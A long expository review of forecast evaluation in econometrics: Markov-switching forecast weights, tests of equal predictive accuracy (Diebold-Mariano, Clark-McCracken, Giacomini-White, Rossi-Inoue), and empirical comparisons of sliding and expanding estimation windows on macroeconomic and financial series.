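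Even a forecaster who knows the current regime can't be sure of the next one. If the means differ by s and the chance of a switch is 5 percent, this uncertainty adds 0.0475s² to the expected squared error, almost as much as the estimation variance of a 20-observation average.

Markov-switching models often fit past data well but forecast worse than simple models. Boot and Pick (2016), in *Optimal forecasts from Markov switching models*, list examples for exchange rates, US output, unemployment and house prices. They suggest that part of the problem is how the standard forecast weights the data. When the regimes are known, it uses only observations from the regime that will govern the next period, even though observations from the other regime can also improve the forecast, just as data from before a break can.

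Suppose m observations come from the next period's regime, r come from the other, and the means differ by d. If the noise variance is the same in both, the best weights are

- (1 + rd²/s²)/(r + m(1 + rd²/s²)) for each observation from the same regime
- 1/(r + m(1 + rd²/s²)) for each observation from the other regime

Pesaran and colleagues derived these weights for a single known break. Each observation's weight depends on its regime, not its place in the order. The excess error equals s² times the weight on each observation from the same regime as the forecast target. With 5 observations from that regime, 45 from the other and a difference of 0.5s between the regimes, the best weights lower the excess error from 0.20s² to 0.115s². In the table's example at origin 105, where the regimes differ by s and 65 observations come from A, they lower it by only about 1.5 percent.

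With more than two regimes, the best forecast may not give the current one the largest weight, because errors from the other regimes can cancel. Boot and Pick give an example with 100 observations, 20 of them from the current regime. The other 80 are split equally between two regimes whose means lie 2.5 standard deviations above and below the current mean. The best forecast is then the plain average of all 100 observations, as with an expanding window. Its excess error is 0.01s², compared with 0.05s² for the current regime alone. A forecaster who doesn't know the regimes can't rely on this, because the errors no longer fully cancel when one of the other two regimes occurs more often than the other.

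Uncertainty about past regimes is a separate source of forecast error. Suppose a series has mean 0 in regime A and mean d in regime B, and an outside indicator gives half of all past periods an 80 percent chance of being in B and the other half a 20 percent chance. Weighting the observations by these probabilities gives estimated means of 0.32d for A and 0.68d for B, because each estimate includes many observations from the wrong regime. If the next period has an 80 percent chance of being in B, the standard forecast weights these two estimates by 20 and 80 percent, which gives 0.61d, although the expected value is 0.8d. More data of the same kind would not remove this bias, but averaging only the past periods with an 80 percent chance of being in B would.

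Boot and Pick therefore derived weights that account for uncertainty about the regimes. In their simulations, inserting estimated probabilities into the formula for known regimes helped only when the regimes were so similar that few people would use a switching model. The weights designed for uncertain regimes improved forecasts substantially when the regimes differed a lot, the probabilities were uncertain and the sample was large. These gains persist in large samples, whereas the gains under known regimes disappear. For US output over 124 quarters, forecasts using the new weights were significantly more accurate than the standard Markov-switching forecast and also improved on a range of linear models. *Forecasting Markov switching vector autoregressions* (Cavicchioli, 2025) extends the approach to models that forecast several series together.

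## Testing whether one model forecasts better than another

When one model has a lower MSFE than another in a walk-forward test, the difference may be due to luck. Econometricians have developed significance tests to check this, but some are valid with only one kind of training window.

### The Diebold-Mariano statistic

The standard test comes from Diebold and Mariano (1995). On each forecast date, the analyst subtracts the second model's squared error from the first's. The result is the loss differential, which is positive when the second model did better. The test statistic is the average loss differential divided by its standard error:

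DM = d̄ / (ω/√P)

Here d̄ is the average loss differential over P forecasts. The long-run variance, ω², is the variance of one loss differential plus twice the sum of its covariances with later ones. If the models are equally accurate and P is large, the statistic roughly follows a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5 percent level.

Suppose the first model's squared error averages 0.05s² more than the second's over 100 forecasts. If the loss differentials are uncorrelated and have a standard deviation of 0.4s², the standard error is 0.04s² and the statistic is 1.25, which is not significant. The same average difference would be significant with about 246 forecasts.

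The covariances matter because forecasts from neighbouring origins share some shocks when the horizon is longer than one period, but they are hard to estimate from few forecasts. Coroneo and Iacone (2020) explain that the test replaces the true long-run variance with an estimate but keeps the normal critical values, which do not account for the error in that estimate. In small samples, the test can therefore indicate that one model forecasts better when the two are equally accurate.

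In walk-forward validation, the forecasts also depend on estimated coefficients. Errors in those estimates change the variance of the average loss differential and require the analyst to define "equally accurate."

### Equal accuracy at the true coefficients

West (1996) compared models at their true coefficients, but the test has to use forecasts based on estimated coefficients. Clark and McCracken (2010), in *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability*, write West's variance as the sum of three parts: the variance with known coefficients, the variance due to estimation error, and the covariance between the two. The weights on the last two parts depend on the training window and on the ratio P/R, where R is the number of observations before the first forecast.

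The simplest example is a test for bias. Suppose the series is a constant mean plus independent noise, each forecast is the average of the training data, and the analyst tests whether the forecast errors average zero. If the mean were known, the average error would have variance s²/P, where s² is the variance of the noise and P is the number of forecasts. West and McCracken derived the factor by which estimating the mean changes this variance.

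| Scheme | Factor, with π = P/R | R = 60, P = 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Expanding window | 1 | 1 |
| Sliding window, P up to R | 1 − π²/3 | – |
| Sliding window, P above R | 2/(3π) | 1/3 |
| Coefficients estimated once | 1 + π | 3 |

If the forecaster estimates the mean only once, every forecast contains the same estimation error, and averaging can't reduce it. Under a sliding window, an unusually high observation raises the error on its own date but lowers each of the next 60 errors by a sixtieth of that amount, so most of its effect on the average error cancels. Under an expanding window, the errors in this example are uncorrelated. In a 5 percent test, an analyst who ignored the factor would wrongly find bias about 26 percent of the time with a single estimate and less than 0.1 percent of the time with the sliding window.

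The ordinary Diebold-Mariano test usually works without correction for estimation error, with either an expanding or a sliding window, if neither model is a special case of the other and the analyst both estimates and compares them by squared error. Least squares chooses the coefficients that minimise squared error, so small errors in the coefficients hardly change the expected squared error.

The correction also vanishes when P is small relative to R, but it is hard to know how small P must be. In West and McCracken's simulations, ignoring estimation error sometimes caused problems even when P/R was 0.25. Clark and McCracken found P/R ratios from 0.05 to 10 in published studies.

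### When one model contains the other

Many comparisons involve nested models, where the larger model adds predictors to the smaller one. If the true coefficients on the extra predictors are zero, the two models give identical forecasts at the true coefficients. Every loss differential is then zero, and so is its variance, but West's theory requires a positive variance. The same problem can arise without nesting. Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, mention two models that each add a different useless predictor.

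For example, suppose the smaller model always forecasts zero, the larger one forecasts the training average ȳ, and the true mean is zero. If the outcome is ε, the loss differential is

ε² − (ε − ȳ)² = 2εȳ − ȳ²

The first term averages zero, but the second always counts against the larger model. With R = 60 and P = 120, the differentials sum to about −1.1s² on average under an expanding window and −2s² under a sliding one. The distribution of the test statistic is therefore not centred on zero and depends on the type of window, the ratio P/R and the number of extra coefficients.

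Clark and McCracken derived the correct distributions for both windows. One of their statistics multiplies P by the smaller model's MSFE minus the larger model's, divided by the larger model's MSFE. They published critical values for simple cases. For others, they use a bootstrap, which generates artificial data to show how the statistic behaves when the extra predictors are useless. For one-period forecasts, it works as follows:

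1. Fit the smaller model to the whole sample and keep its fitted values.
2. Fit the larger model and keep its residuals.
3. Multiply each residual by a random draw from a standard normal distribution and add it to the fitted value for the same date. The resulting series follows the smaller model.
4. Run the walk-forward comparison on this series, with the same training window as in the real test, and calculate the statistic.
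5. Repeat the last two steps many times. The larger model wins at the 5 percent level if the real statistic exceeds 95 percent of the artificial ones.

Clark and West (2006, 2007) proposed a shortcut that adds the squared difference between the two forecasts to each loss differential. In the example, this adds ȳ² and leaves 2εȳ, which averages zero, so normal critical values are approximately correct.

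All these tests have the null hypothesis that the extra coefficients are zero. A predictor can have a real effect and still make forecasts worse, if estimating its coefficient adds more error than including the predictor removes. Clark and McCracken (2009), in *Nested Forecast Model Comparisons*, simulated cases in which these two amounts were equal, so that both models forecast equally well under an expanding window. At the 10 percent significance level, a test correctly rejected zero coefficients in favour of the larger model in 22 to 46 percent of the simulated datasets, even though switching to it would not have improved the forecasts.

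Diebold objects in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy Twenty Years Later* that an analyst who only wants to know whether a coefficient is zero could test it on the full sample without simulating any forecasts. He adds that the Diebold-Mariano test was meant for comparing forecasts, not models. In *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, Rossi (2021) defends out-of-sample tests of models as a check on overfitting and on relationships that change over time, but acknowledges that they may be less likely than full-sample tests to detect a real effect. Rossi says that accuracy at the true coefficients mainly interests researchers looking for the right economic model, while practitioners care about accuracy with the data they have.

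### Equal accuracy with the data available

Giacomini and White test whether two forecasting methods are equally accurate, counting estimation error as part of each method, so they don't need to correct for it. Their theory also allows nested models, because forecasts based on a short window keep differing even when the larger model's extra coefficients are zero.

The choice between forecasting zero and forecasting the training average shows why the theory excludes expanding windows. If the true mean is 0.1s, the two forecasts have equal expected squared error when the window holds 100 observations, by the break-even formula given earlier. A sliding window of 100 keeps them equal at every origin. With an expanding window that grows from 60 to 180 observations, the zero forecast's expected squared error is 0.007s² lower at the start and 0.004s² higher at the end. If the window kept growing,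 estimation error would shrink toward zero, and the problem with nested models would return.

Giacomini and White's theory also allowed a model that the forecaster estimates once and never refits. *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability* (McCracken, 2020) gave a counterexample in which the test statistic grows without limit even though the null hypothesis is true.

McCracken's 2019 paper shows why by comparing a forecast of zero with the training average. Before seeing any data, the forecaster expects the two to be equally accurate. But once the forecaster estimates the mean, the estimate is either closer to the true mean than zero is or further from it, and this stays the same for every later forecast. More forecasts only make the difference easier to detect.

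The result also contradicts Diebold's 2015 claim that the test is valid whenever the loss differentials have a constant mean and stable covariances. The loss differentials in the example meet both conditions, but the correlation between them doesn't fade as they get further apart in time.

Under a sliding window of R periods, the correlation fades, but slowly. Two forecasts made fewer than R periods apart share training observations, so loss differentials are correlated over R − 1 lags even for one-period-ahead forecasts. With a 60-month window and 120 forecasts, the analyst must estimate 59 covariances from 120 loss differentials. Including all of them adds a lot of noise to the standard error, but omitting most of them can bias it.

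McCracken used a standard rule that includes only a few covariances. The table shows how often the test found a difference at the 5 percent level between equally accurate methods trained on 25 observations.

| Number of forecasts | 25 | 75 | 125 | 175 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated once, one period ahead | 15% | 24% | 33% | 39% | 70% |
| Sliding window, one period ahead | 7% | 5% | 5% | 4% | 3% |
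| Sliding window, 12 periods ahead | 20% | 11% | 10% | 9% | 7% |

Results for sliding windows of 75 to 175 observations were similar. For forecasts one period ahead, the false rejection rate was mostly between 3 and 7 percent, and it reached 9 percent with only 25 forecasts.

The test often missed real differences. In one case the true mean was 0.2s and the sliding window held 175 observations, so the training average's expected squared error was about 0.034s² lower than the zero forecast's. The test detected this difference in only 15 percent of the samples with 175 forecasts and in 79 percent of those with 1,000. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that two methods are equally good.

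### Can two forecasts always be equally promising?

Giacomini and White also have a stricter, conditional hypothesis, under which nothing the forecaster knows at an origin helps to predict which method will do better next. Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, argue that this can hardly ever be true. If the forecasts are f₁ and f₂ and the outcome's expected value, given the data so far, is μ, the expected loss differential is

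(f₁ − f₂)(f₁ + f₂ − 2μ)

This is zero only if the forecasts are identical or μ lies exactly halfway between them. If one forecast is zero and the other is the training average, the true mean would have to equal half the training average at every origin, which is impossible for a constant mean when the training average changes. Zhu and Timmermann find it unnatural for an economic process to depend on how someone estimates a model of it. They also prove that the hypothesis fails under a sliding window whenever the outcome's expected value depends on data older than the window.

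McCracken replied later in 2020 with a case in which the conditional hypothesis holds. Each observation's expected value is half the average of the previous R observations, and the forecaster happens to use a sliding window of exactly R. Zhu and Timmermann's statement that the hypothesis can't hold under a sliding window is therefore too strong. But McCracken largely agrees with them, calling such examples "strange and very unlikely to ever exist in economic data". For the hypothesis to hold for two banks' inflation forecasts, expected inflation would have to lie midway between them every month. The first bank could not tie with both the second bank and a third whose forecasts sometimes differed from the second's.

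If the hypothesis is almost always false, a useful test must usually reject it. In McCracken's simulations with up to 175 forecasts and the wrong window length, the simpler version of the test generally rejected the hypothesis less than 25 percent of the time.

The conditional test can also mislead someone who uses it to compare average accuracy. Under the conditional hypothesis, one-period-ahead loss differentials are uncorrelated, so the test leaves out their covariances. In simulations with 1,000 forecasts, Zhu and Timmermann compared a forecast of zero with a 10-observation average that was equally accurate on average. When the noise was heavily skewed, a 5 percent test without covariances rejected equal accuracy 51 percent of the time, and the usual Diebold-Mariano test, which includes some covariances, rejected it 34 percent of the time. With mildly skewed noise, both tests rejected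 it close to 5 percent of the time.

For sliding windows, they recommend dividing the loss differentials into a few consecutive blocks and applying an ordinary t-test to the block averages. If the blocks are long, their averages are nearly independent, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate any covariances. With two blocks, this test rejected equal accuracy 8 percent of the time in the heavily skewed case. But its critical value is 12.7 instead of 1.96, so the test will miss many real differences.

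Zhu and Timmermann's example for the expanding window uses a series with a true mean of zero. One forecast is the average of all t past observations, and the other is deliberately wrong by s/√t. Both have an excess error of s²/t at every origin, so they are equally accurate on average. The next table shows how often a nominal 5 percent test without covariances falsely rejects in large samples.

| Share of the sample before the first forecast | False rejections |
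|---|---|
| 5% | 24.7% |
| 25% | 19.6% |
| 50% | 15.8% |
| 75% | 9.9% |
| 95% | 6.2% |

Under an expanding window, each training set contains all the earlier ones, so a bad estimate at the first origin still affects later forecasts. A model estimated only once has a similar problem, but here new data gradually correct the estimate. A late first origin helps because the estimate then contains little error and changes little during the evaluation period. The second forecast is artificial, so the percentages may not apply to real comparisons. But the example shows that normal critical values can be wrong under an expanding window even when the two methods are equally accurate at every origin.

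### A test for both windows

In a 2009 paper, published in revised form in 2015, Clark and McCracken show how to test nested models' accuracy with the available data under either an expanding or a sliding window. They require the models to be equally accurate only on average over the evaluation period, not at every forecast origin.

For the zero forecast and the training average, this means that the squared mean equals the average estimation variance. That variance averages s²/R under a sliding window of R observations and about s² × ln(1 + P/R)/P under an expanding one. With R = 60 and P = 120, the two forecasts tie at a true mean of 0.129s under the sliding window and 0.096s under the expanding one. If the true mean is 0.11s, the zero forecast is better than the sliding average but worse than the expanding one. Two analysts who use different windows on the same data can therefore correctly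 reach opposite conclusions.

To obtain critical values, Clark and McCracken change the first step of their bootstrap. They estimate the larger model under the constraint that its extra coefficients are just large enough for the two models to forecast equally well, then use its fitted values to generate the artificial data. They prove that this works in large samples if the larger model has only one extra coefficient, or if the forecasts are one period ahead and the noise variance is constant.

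In simulations with an expanding window and a 10 percent significance level, the test rejected a true hypothesis of equal accuracy 8 to 10 percent of the time for forecasts one quarter ahead and 12 to 15 percent of the time for forecasts four quarters ahead. Results for the sliding window were similar. When the larger model was more accurate, the test detected this in 43 to 82 percent of samples.

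Some of Clark and McCracken's simulation results disagree with what Giacomini and White's theory suggests. The theory justifies normal critical values only for sliding windows, and only when the number of forecasts is large relative to the training length. But in Clark and McCracken's one-quarter-ahead tests, normal critical values were more accurate under the expanding window, and less accurate when there were many forecasts relative to the training length. Part of the disagreement arises because Clark and McCracken used one-sided tests, which check only whether the larger model is better. With two-sided tests, like those of Giacomini and White, the share of false rejections one quarter ahead was about right under both windows.

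### Searching over windows and split points

The critical values discussed so far assume that the analyst chose the window before seeing the results. Analysts have wide freedom in this choice. Rossi and Inoue list exchange-rate studies that used windows of 93, 120 and 216 monthly observations, and others that used 42 to 104 quarterly observations.

Rossi and Inoue simulated an analyst who tries many window lengths and reports the most significant result. With 200 observations and equally good models, trying every length from 30 to 170 led to false rejections in 17.5 to 25.3 percent of samples, depending on the test, at a nominal level of 5 percent. Trying only five lengths still raised the rate above 13 percent. The excess false rejections persist in large samples.

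An analyst who tries only one window length may miss a real difference between the models. For instance, if a predictor helps only after a structural break, a test with a long window may not detect the improvement.

Rossi and Inoue therefore calculate the test statistic for every window length between 15 and 85 percent of the sample. They then use one of two summaries, each with its own critical value:

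- The largest statistic, ignoring its sign, corresponds to an analyst who reports the best result. For models that aren't nested, it must exceed 2.75 at the 5 percent level, compared with 1.96 for a single window chosen in advance.
- The average of the statistics, again ignoring signs, gives every length equal weight. It must exceed 1.74.

The method also works for expanding windows, where the analyst varies the first forecast origin instead of the window length. For nested models, the critical values depend on the scheme. With one extra predictor, the critical value for the maximum of Rossi and Inoue's statistic is 5.21 under a sliding window and 3.06 under an expanding one.

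In these tests, a longer training window delays the first forecast, so the statistics for different window lengths cover different dates. A significant result with short windows could therefore come from the additional early forecasts rather than from dropping old data.

For Giacomini and White's hypothesis, Rossi and Inoue use the smallest statistic instead, and reject the hypothesis only if the difference is significant at every window length they consider. They do this because two methods that tie at one length usually don't tie at others. In the earlier example with a true mean of 0.1s, the methods tie only at a length of 100, so a significant difference at another length is no evidence against a tie at 100.

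Hansen and Timmermann, who had warned that results depend on where the analyst splits the sample, developed a similar correction. Rossi and Inoue describe it as a test for nested models under an expanding window, based on the p-values from different split points. It accounts for the possibility that the analyst picked the most favourable split, but Hansen and Timmermann did not study how well it detects predictability that changes over time.

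Rossi and Inoue applied their test to monthly exchange rates from March 1973 to January 2008. They compared two economic models with a random walk, which forecasts no change and is notoriously hard to beat. One model used the difference between two countries' interest rates, and the other used differences in inflation and in output relative to trend.

With a single 120-month window, the interest-rate model was significantly better for Canada and Italy, as was the other model for Canada and the United Kingdom. Testing over many windows gave much more evidence for the economic models, even though the critical values were stricter. Most of this evidence came from short windows, and Rossi and Inoue attribute this to relationships that change over time.

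Two models tested on ten countries would give 20 comparisons, but missing interest-rate data for two countries leaves 18. If neither model had any predictive ability, about one comparison would be significant at the 5 percent level by chance. Rossi and Inoue acknowledge this risk, but their test does not correct for it. They test whether the economic variables have any predictive value at the true coefficients, so a significant result doesn't mean that the model had a lower MSFE than the random walk.

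For the British pound, Rossi reports that the interest-rate model's MSFE was 1.6 percent higher than the random walk's over the whole period. But averages over a long evaluation period can hide changes in which model is better. Giacomini and Rossi (2010) designed a fluctuation test to detect such changes. It calculates the Diebold-Mariano statistic over a sliding stretch of forecast dates and compares the largest value with a critical value that allows for the repeated testing. By this test, the interest-rate model forecast the pound better than the random walk in the mid-1980s, but not afterwards.

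## What comparisons on real series have found

When researchers have run both windows on the same real series, neither window has consistently forecast better, and the two errors usually differ by less than 10 percent. Structural change alone doesn't determine which is better. Stock and Watson found in 1996 that many US macroeconomic models have unstable parameters, yet expanding windows often forecast such series better.

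### Twelve economic series over 28 years

After their simulations, Clark and McCracken turned to 12 real forecasting problems, each one period ahead. The sliding window held ten years of data, except for the exchange rate, where it held six because the data began only in 1973. The table shows how much the sliding window changed the root mean squared error relative to the expanding window. The number of coefficients includes the constant.

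| Series | Coefficients | 1976–1989 | 1990–2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK GDP growth | 2 | +3.9% | −12.0% |
| Canadian GDP growth | 2 | −1.1% | −13.7% |
| Italian GDP growth | 2 | −0.6% | −8.8% |
| US three-month interest rate | 2 | +2.7% | −25.3% |
| US GDP growth | 4 | −2.2% | −4.1% |
| Japanese GDP growth | 4 | −6.3% | −7.3% |
| French GDP growth | 5 | +0.9% | +3.4% |
| German GDP growth | 5 | +1.2% | +4.3% |
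| US core inflation | 5 | +4.8% | +10.2% |
| S&P 500 excess returns | 5 | +3.9% | +5.2% |
| Dollar–Swiss franc rate (from 1980) | 11 | +4.8% | +8.2% |
| US unemployment rate | 13 | +3.0% | +1.2% |

The expanding window had the smaller error in 14 of the 24 comparisons, including 9 of the 12 for the United States. Clark and McCracken found this notable because there was earlier evidence of instability in many of these series. But when the sliding window had the smaller error, the difference was often larger. On average, the sliding window lowered the error by 1 percent, almost all of it from the interest rate in the second period.

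The expanding window won all 12 comparisons in which the model had five or more coefficients, while the sliding window won 10 of the 12 in which it had four or fewer. This fits the rule ks²/n, which implies that, if nothing had changed, using 40 quarters instead of about 120 would raise the root mean squared error by about 4 percent with five coefficients and 1.6 percent with two. Part of the pattern may be coincidence, though, because there are only 12 series and they are not all independent. Five of the six small models forecast GDP growth in countries whose business cycles are related.

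Chance could explain many of the individual results. If the process were stable, the difference in error between the two windows over 56 quarterly forecasts would have a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points with five coefficients and about 2.5 with two. The French and German results are therefore what a stable process would produce. But the errors of the four two-coefficient models in the second period fell by 9 to 25 percent, when a stable process would have led to a slight rise, so the relationships had probably changed.

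The interest rate forecasts show how much timing matters. The model predicts the quarterly change in the three-month Treasury bill rate from the gap between the six-month and three-month rates. Interest rates swung sharply around 1980, and the expanding window's error was three times as large in 1976–1989 as in 1990–2003. From 1993 on, the ten-year window no longer included any of those swings, but the expanding window still did.

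Results for the other two financial series do not support the custom of using sliding windows in finance. For stock returns, the ten-year window raised the mean squared error by 8 percent in the first period and 11 percent in the second. These are large increases for a series so hard to predict, and the second is about three times what the rule ks²/n predicts. One predictor, the ratio of dividends to prices, moves slowly, so ten years may contain too few of its swings to estimate its effect.

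Shrinking the sliding-window coefficients towards the expanding-window ones was safer than using either window alone, because it never raised the error by more than 0.9 percent in the 24 comparisons.

*A Comparison of Forecasting Procedures For Macroeconomic Series* reports similarly mixed results for a different set of methods. It covers many important macroeconomic series and finds structural breaks in the vast majority of them. No single method consistently forecast best. Modelling the breaks explicitly was often important, but in many other cases a simple regression on a sliding window did well.

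### Forecasts made just after a break

Clark and McCracken's comparison covers long periods, in which breaks may be recent or decades old. Hännikäinen (2016), in *Selection of an estimation window in the presence of data revisions*, looked only at forecasts made soon after a break. The forecasts were of US GDP growth after the third quarter of 2008 and GDP deflator inflation after the first quarter of 1982. Each model predicted the next quarter from the current one.

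Statistical agencies revise both series for years, so Hännikäinen used the figures that forecasters had at the time. The forecaster can fit the model to the latest version of all past figures then available or to each figure as first published. The analyst can score the forecast against the first published outcome or the revised one. The table gives the range, across these four combinations, of the change in root mean squared error relative to an expanding window.

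| Series and evaluation period | 20-quarter window | 40-quarter window |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 10 forecasts | +3 to +21% | 0 to +12% |
| GDP growth, 20 forecasts | +2 to +19% | −1 to +11% |
| Inflation, 10 forecasts | +46 to +53% | +29 to +35% |
| Inflation, 20 forecasts | +9 to +19% | +10 to +18% |
| Change in inflation, 10 forecasts | +6 to +22% | −4 to +5% |

The expanding window did better in nearly every case, even though old data should be most misleading soon after a break. Hännikäinen suggests that both breaks mainly changed the volatility of the series and lowered their means, and the expanding window did well after such changes in simulations. A sliding window also contains mostly old data in the first few quarters after a break.

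That does not explain why the sliding windows did so much worse for inflation. A likely reason is that inflation returned to an earlier level, and the sliding windows had dropped most or all of the early observations that resembled the new conditions. Hännikäinen's break tests detected one change in early 1973 and another in late 1981, and inflation was lower before 1973 than in the years between. At the first forecast, 29 of the expanding window's 66 quarters came from before 1973, compared with 3 of the 40 in the longer sliding window and none of the 20 in the shorter one.

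The last row of the table supports this explanation. When the model forecast the change in inflation instead of its level, the average level of past inflation no longer mattered, and the 40-quarter window did about as well as the expanding one. The expanding window's error also fell, by 7 to 19 percent. Hännikäinen concludes that sliding windows never gave the most accurate forecasts, but in one of these four cases the 40-quarter window was the most accurate, with an error half a percent below the expanding window's.

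Ten forecasts is a very small sample, and Hännikäinen chose both starting dates by looking for observations that differed considerably from earlier ones. Using 20 inflation forecasts instead of ten cut the 40-quarter window's disadvantage from about a third to between 10 and 18 percent. The result is good evidence about two episodes but doesn't establish how the windows usually compare after a break.

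### Monthly inflation and daily volatility

Hassler and Pohle tested several window lengths on much longer evaluation periods. They forecast year-over-year US inflation one month ahead, using monthly data from 1948 to 2017 and making forecasts from January 1988 on. They compared all windows on forecasts for the same dates. The table gives the change in mean squared error relative to an expanding window that began with 360 months. The fractional model uses the halfway differencing described earlier.

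| Window (months) | Autoregression, 1 month ahead | Autoregression, 6 months | Fractional model, 1 month | Fractional model, 6 months | Average of past values, 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | +45% | +90% | +27% | +12% | −46% |
| 120 | +1.0% | +8.9% | −1.0% | +1.6% | −31% |
| 180 | −1.1% | +3.2% | −2.1% | −0.6% | −16% |
| 240 | −2.7% | −4.6% | −1.5% | −4.7% | +2% |
| 360 | −0.8% | −3.5% | −1.0% | −1.0% | +17% |

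Hassler and Pohle recommend windows of 120 to 240 months for monthly inflation. The table supports the upper end more clearly than the lower. A 240-month window beat the expanding one with both models at both horizons, while a 120-month window raised the autoregression's error by 8.9 percent six months ahead. Hassler and Pohle report very similar results for other horizons and inflation series. The gains from the best window are small, however, and choosing the best of five lengths after seeing the results exaggerates them.

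A short window made the autoregression much less accurate and the average of past values much more accurate. The average has only one parameter to estimate and can follow a change in the level of inflation only by dropping old data, whereas the autoregression already starts from the latest values. The autoregression was also far more accurate. Even with its best window, the average had more than 40 times the squared error of either model one month ahead. A comparison that used only the average would greatly overstate how much a sliding window helps a reasonable model.

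The average also did worse with a 360-month window than with the expanding window. In the years after 1988, the 360-month window still included all the high inflation of the 1970s but gradually dropped the low inflation of the early 1960s. Inflation was low again in most of the evaluation period, so keeping the oldest data helped, as it did in Hännikäinen's forecasts for the early 1980s.

With exponential smoothing, every sliding window did worse than the expanding one, by 2 to 8 percent at both horizons. Dropping the oldest data hardly changes how fast this method adapts, but it leaves fewer observations for estimating how quickly the weights should decline.

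Hassler and Pohle also forecast the daily volatility of the S&P 500 from 2000 to 2018, measured from price changes over five-minute intervals. They compared sliding windows of 125 to 1,000 days with an expanding window that started at 1,000 days. With the fractional model, every sliding window of at least 250 days had a squared error within 1 percent of the expanding window's, both one and five days ahead. They conclude that window length hardly matters as long as the window isn't too short.

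That conclusion holds less well for the autoregression. Windows of 250 to 1,000 days raised its squared error by 1 to 2 percent one day ahead and by 3 to 5 percent five days ahead. The expanding window was best at both horizons, although the period included the 2008 financial crisis.

### Since the pandemic

Hall, Tavlas and Wang (2023), in *Forecasting inflation*, tried a range of moving-window methods on inflation in the United States, the euro area and the United Kingdom and found no clear benefit. Combining forecasts with weights that changed over time did help.

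Giannellis, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Policymaking in periods of structural changes and structural breaks*, propose that the usefulness of sliding windows depends on the era. Early studies, mostly with data from before 2000, found them useful, while later studies of data from the mid-1990s to 2020 did not. Giannellis and colleagues suggest that the later period had little structural change for a sliding window to adapt to. The shocks of the early 2020s made inflation and other series unstable again, so sliding windows may have regained their usefulness. Their study set out to assess this conjecture.

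In Clark and McCracken's results, sliding windows won only 4 of 12 comparisons in 1976–1989, which included the 1979 oil shock and the fall in inflation after 1981. They won 6 of 12 in the calmer years from 1990 to 2003, and by larger margins. A sliding window may therefore help most some years after a period of turbulence, once it has dropped the turbulent data. If the same holds for the 2020s, the benefit would depend on whether the new conditions last.

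Cubadda, Margaritella and Prifti (2026), in *Broken Adaptive Ridge in High-Dimensional Vector Autoregressions*, provide some evidence about how the choice of window affects the ranking of models. Using data to the end of 2025, they forecast monthly US consumer price inflation from its last four values and about 120 other economic series. They compared five methods that shrink coefficients or set them to zero, including their own, broken adaptive ridge. They ran the main tests with a sliding window and repeated them with an expanding one.

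They report the same conclusions under both schemes for 1990–2019. Broken adaptive ridge did best one month ahead under both, with an error about 13 percent below that of a simple autoregression. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two windows held much the same data. The sliding window had 360 months for forecasts up to 2000 and 492 months from 2001. The data began in January 1960, so each length covered the whole available history when it was first used. Before 2020, the sliding window never left out more than a third of the observations.

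Their tables also contain an exception for forecasts 12 months ahead, where broken adaptive ridge had a root mean squared error 2 percent above the autoregression's with the sliding window and 37 percent above it with the expanding one. Its mean absolute error was only 2 and 7 percent higher, respectively, so a few very large errors must account for most of the difference. The sliding-window results alone would not have shown this risk.

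The schemes' results differed more during the pandemic. The table gives each method's root mean squared error for one-month-ahead forecasts in 2020 and 2021, divided by that of the autoregression.

| Method | Sliding window | Expanding window |
|---|---|---|
| Broken adaptive ridge | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Adaptive lasso, starting from ridge | 1.07 | 0.84 |
| Adaptive lasso, starting from lasso | 1.29 | 1.01 |
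| Lasso | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| SCAD | 1.22 | 0.82 |

Only the lasso beat the autoregression with the sliding window, while four of the five methods did with the expanding window. For three methods, then, the choice of window changed whether the 120 extra series appeared worth using. Cubadda and colleagues describe the differences between the schemes in this period as minor, and the lasso did rank first under both. The period has only 24 months, so a few extreme forecasts could have caused the three reversals.

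In 2022–2025, the two schemes' results were closer again. One month ahead, all five methods beat the autoregression, by 7 to 13 percent with the sliding window and 7 to 12 percent with the expanding one. These ratios compare each method with an autoregression, not one window with the other, so they can't show whether sliding windows have become more accurate since the pandemic.

### Why the results differ

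A longer series increases the difference between the two windows but does not by itself favour either. In Clark and McCracken's comparisons, the sliding window's average advantage for models with up to four coefficients grew from 0.6 percent in the first period to 12 percent in the second. For larger models, its average disadvantage grew from 3 to 5 percent.

The number of observations per coefficient in the window matters. Forty quarters were enough for a regression with two coefficients but too few for one with five. Among daily volatility forecasts, 250 observations were nearly enough even for the autoregression. This ratio can't be the whole explanation, since the stock-return model had 24 observations per coefficient and still did worse with the sliding window. It also matters how much the predictors explain. If they explain almost nothing, changes in their coefficients hardly affect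 the forecast, and dropping data mainly adds noise.

Which window forecasts better depends less on the size of a change than on whether it lasts. The fall in inflation in the early 1980s was large, but it brought inflation back towards levels already in the expanding window. The drop in GDP in 2008 was also large, but growth recovered, so giving the crisis more weight could do little to improve forecasts. The sliding window's largest advantage was in forecasting the interest rate, and it came after the turbulence around 1980 had ended and dropped out of the window.

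Short windows hurt autoregressive forecasts more at longer horizons. Moving from one to six months ahead doubled the 60-month window's penalty for inflation, and moving from one to five days ahead nearly tripled the 250-day window's penalty for volatility. To forecast several periods ahead, an autoregression reuses its own earlier forecasts as inputs, so errors in the coefficients can accumulate. For the fractional model, the penalty for using 60 months fell instead, from 27 to 12 percent. The horizon can't explain why Clark and McCracken's results disagree with Hännikäinen's, because both sets of results are for forecasts one period ahead.

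### What selective publication could do

Researchers and journals tend to prefer results in which a new method improves on an old one, which could distort the published record. Suppose the two windows are equally accurate and chance moves the measured difference by 4 percentage points, as in the example with five coefficients and 56 forecasts. If only the comparisons in which the newer method wins are published, the reported improvements will average about 3 percent. Many differences between windows in this literature are no larger than that. This selection could not plausibly produce the 25 percent reduction for the interest rate.

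The direction of the distortion depends on what the researchers want to show. Someone who proposes a method for unstable series has a reason to choose series with breaks, which may favour sliding windows. Someone who proposes a complicated alternative may prefer series on which both expanding and sliding windows do badly. Clark and McCracken were promoting combinations of the two windows, so they had little reason to favour either, and they reported several series on which their own methods did not help. Hassler and Pohle were mainly interested in the fractional model, and Cubadda and colleagues put the expanding window in an appendix as a check. These side results are probably less distorted than the main result of a paper about windows.

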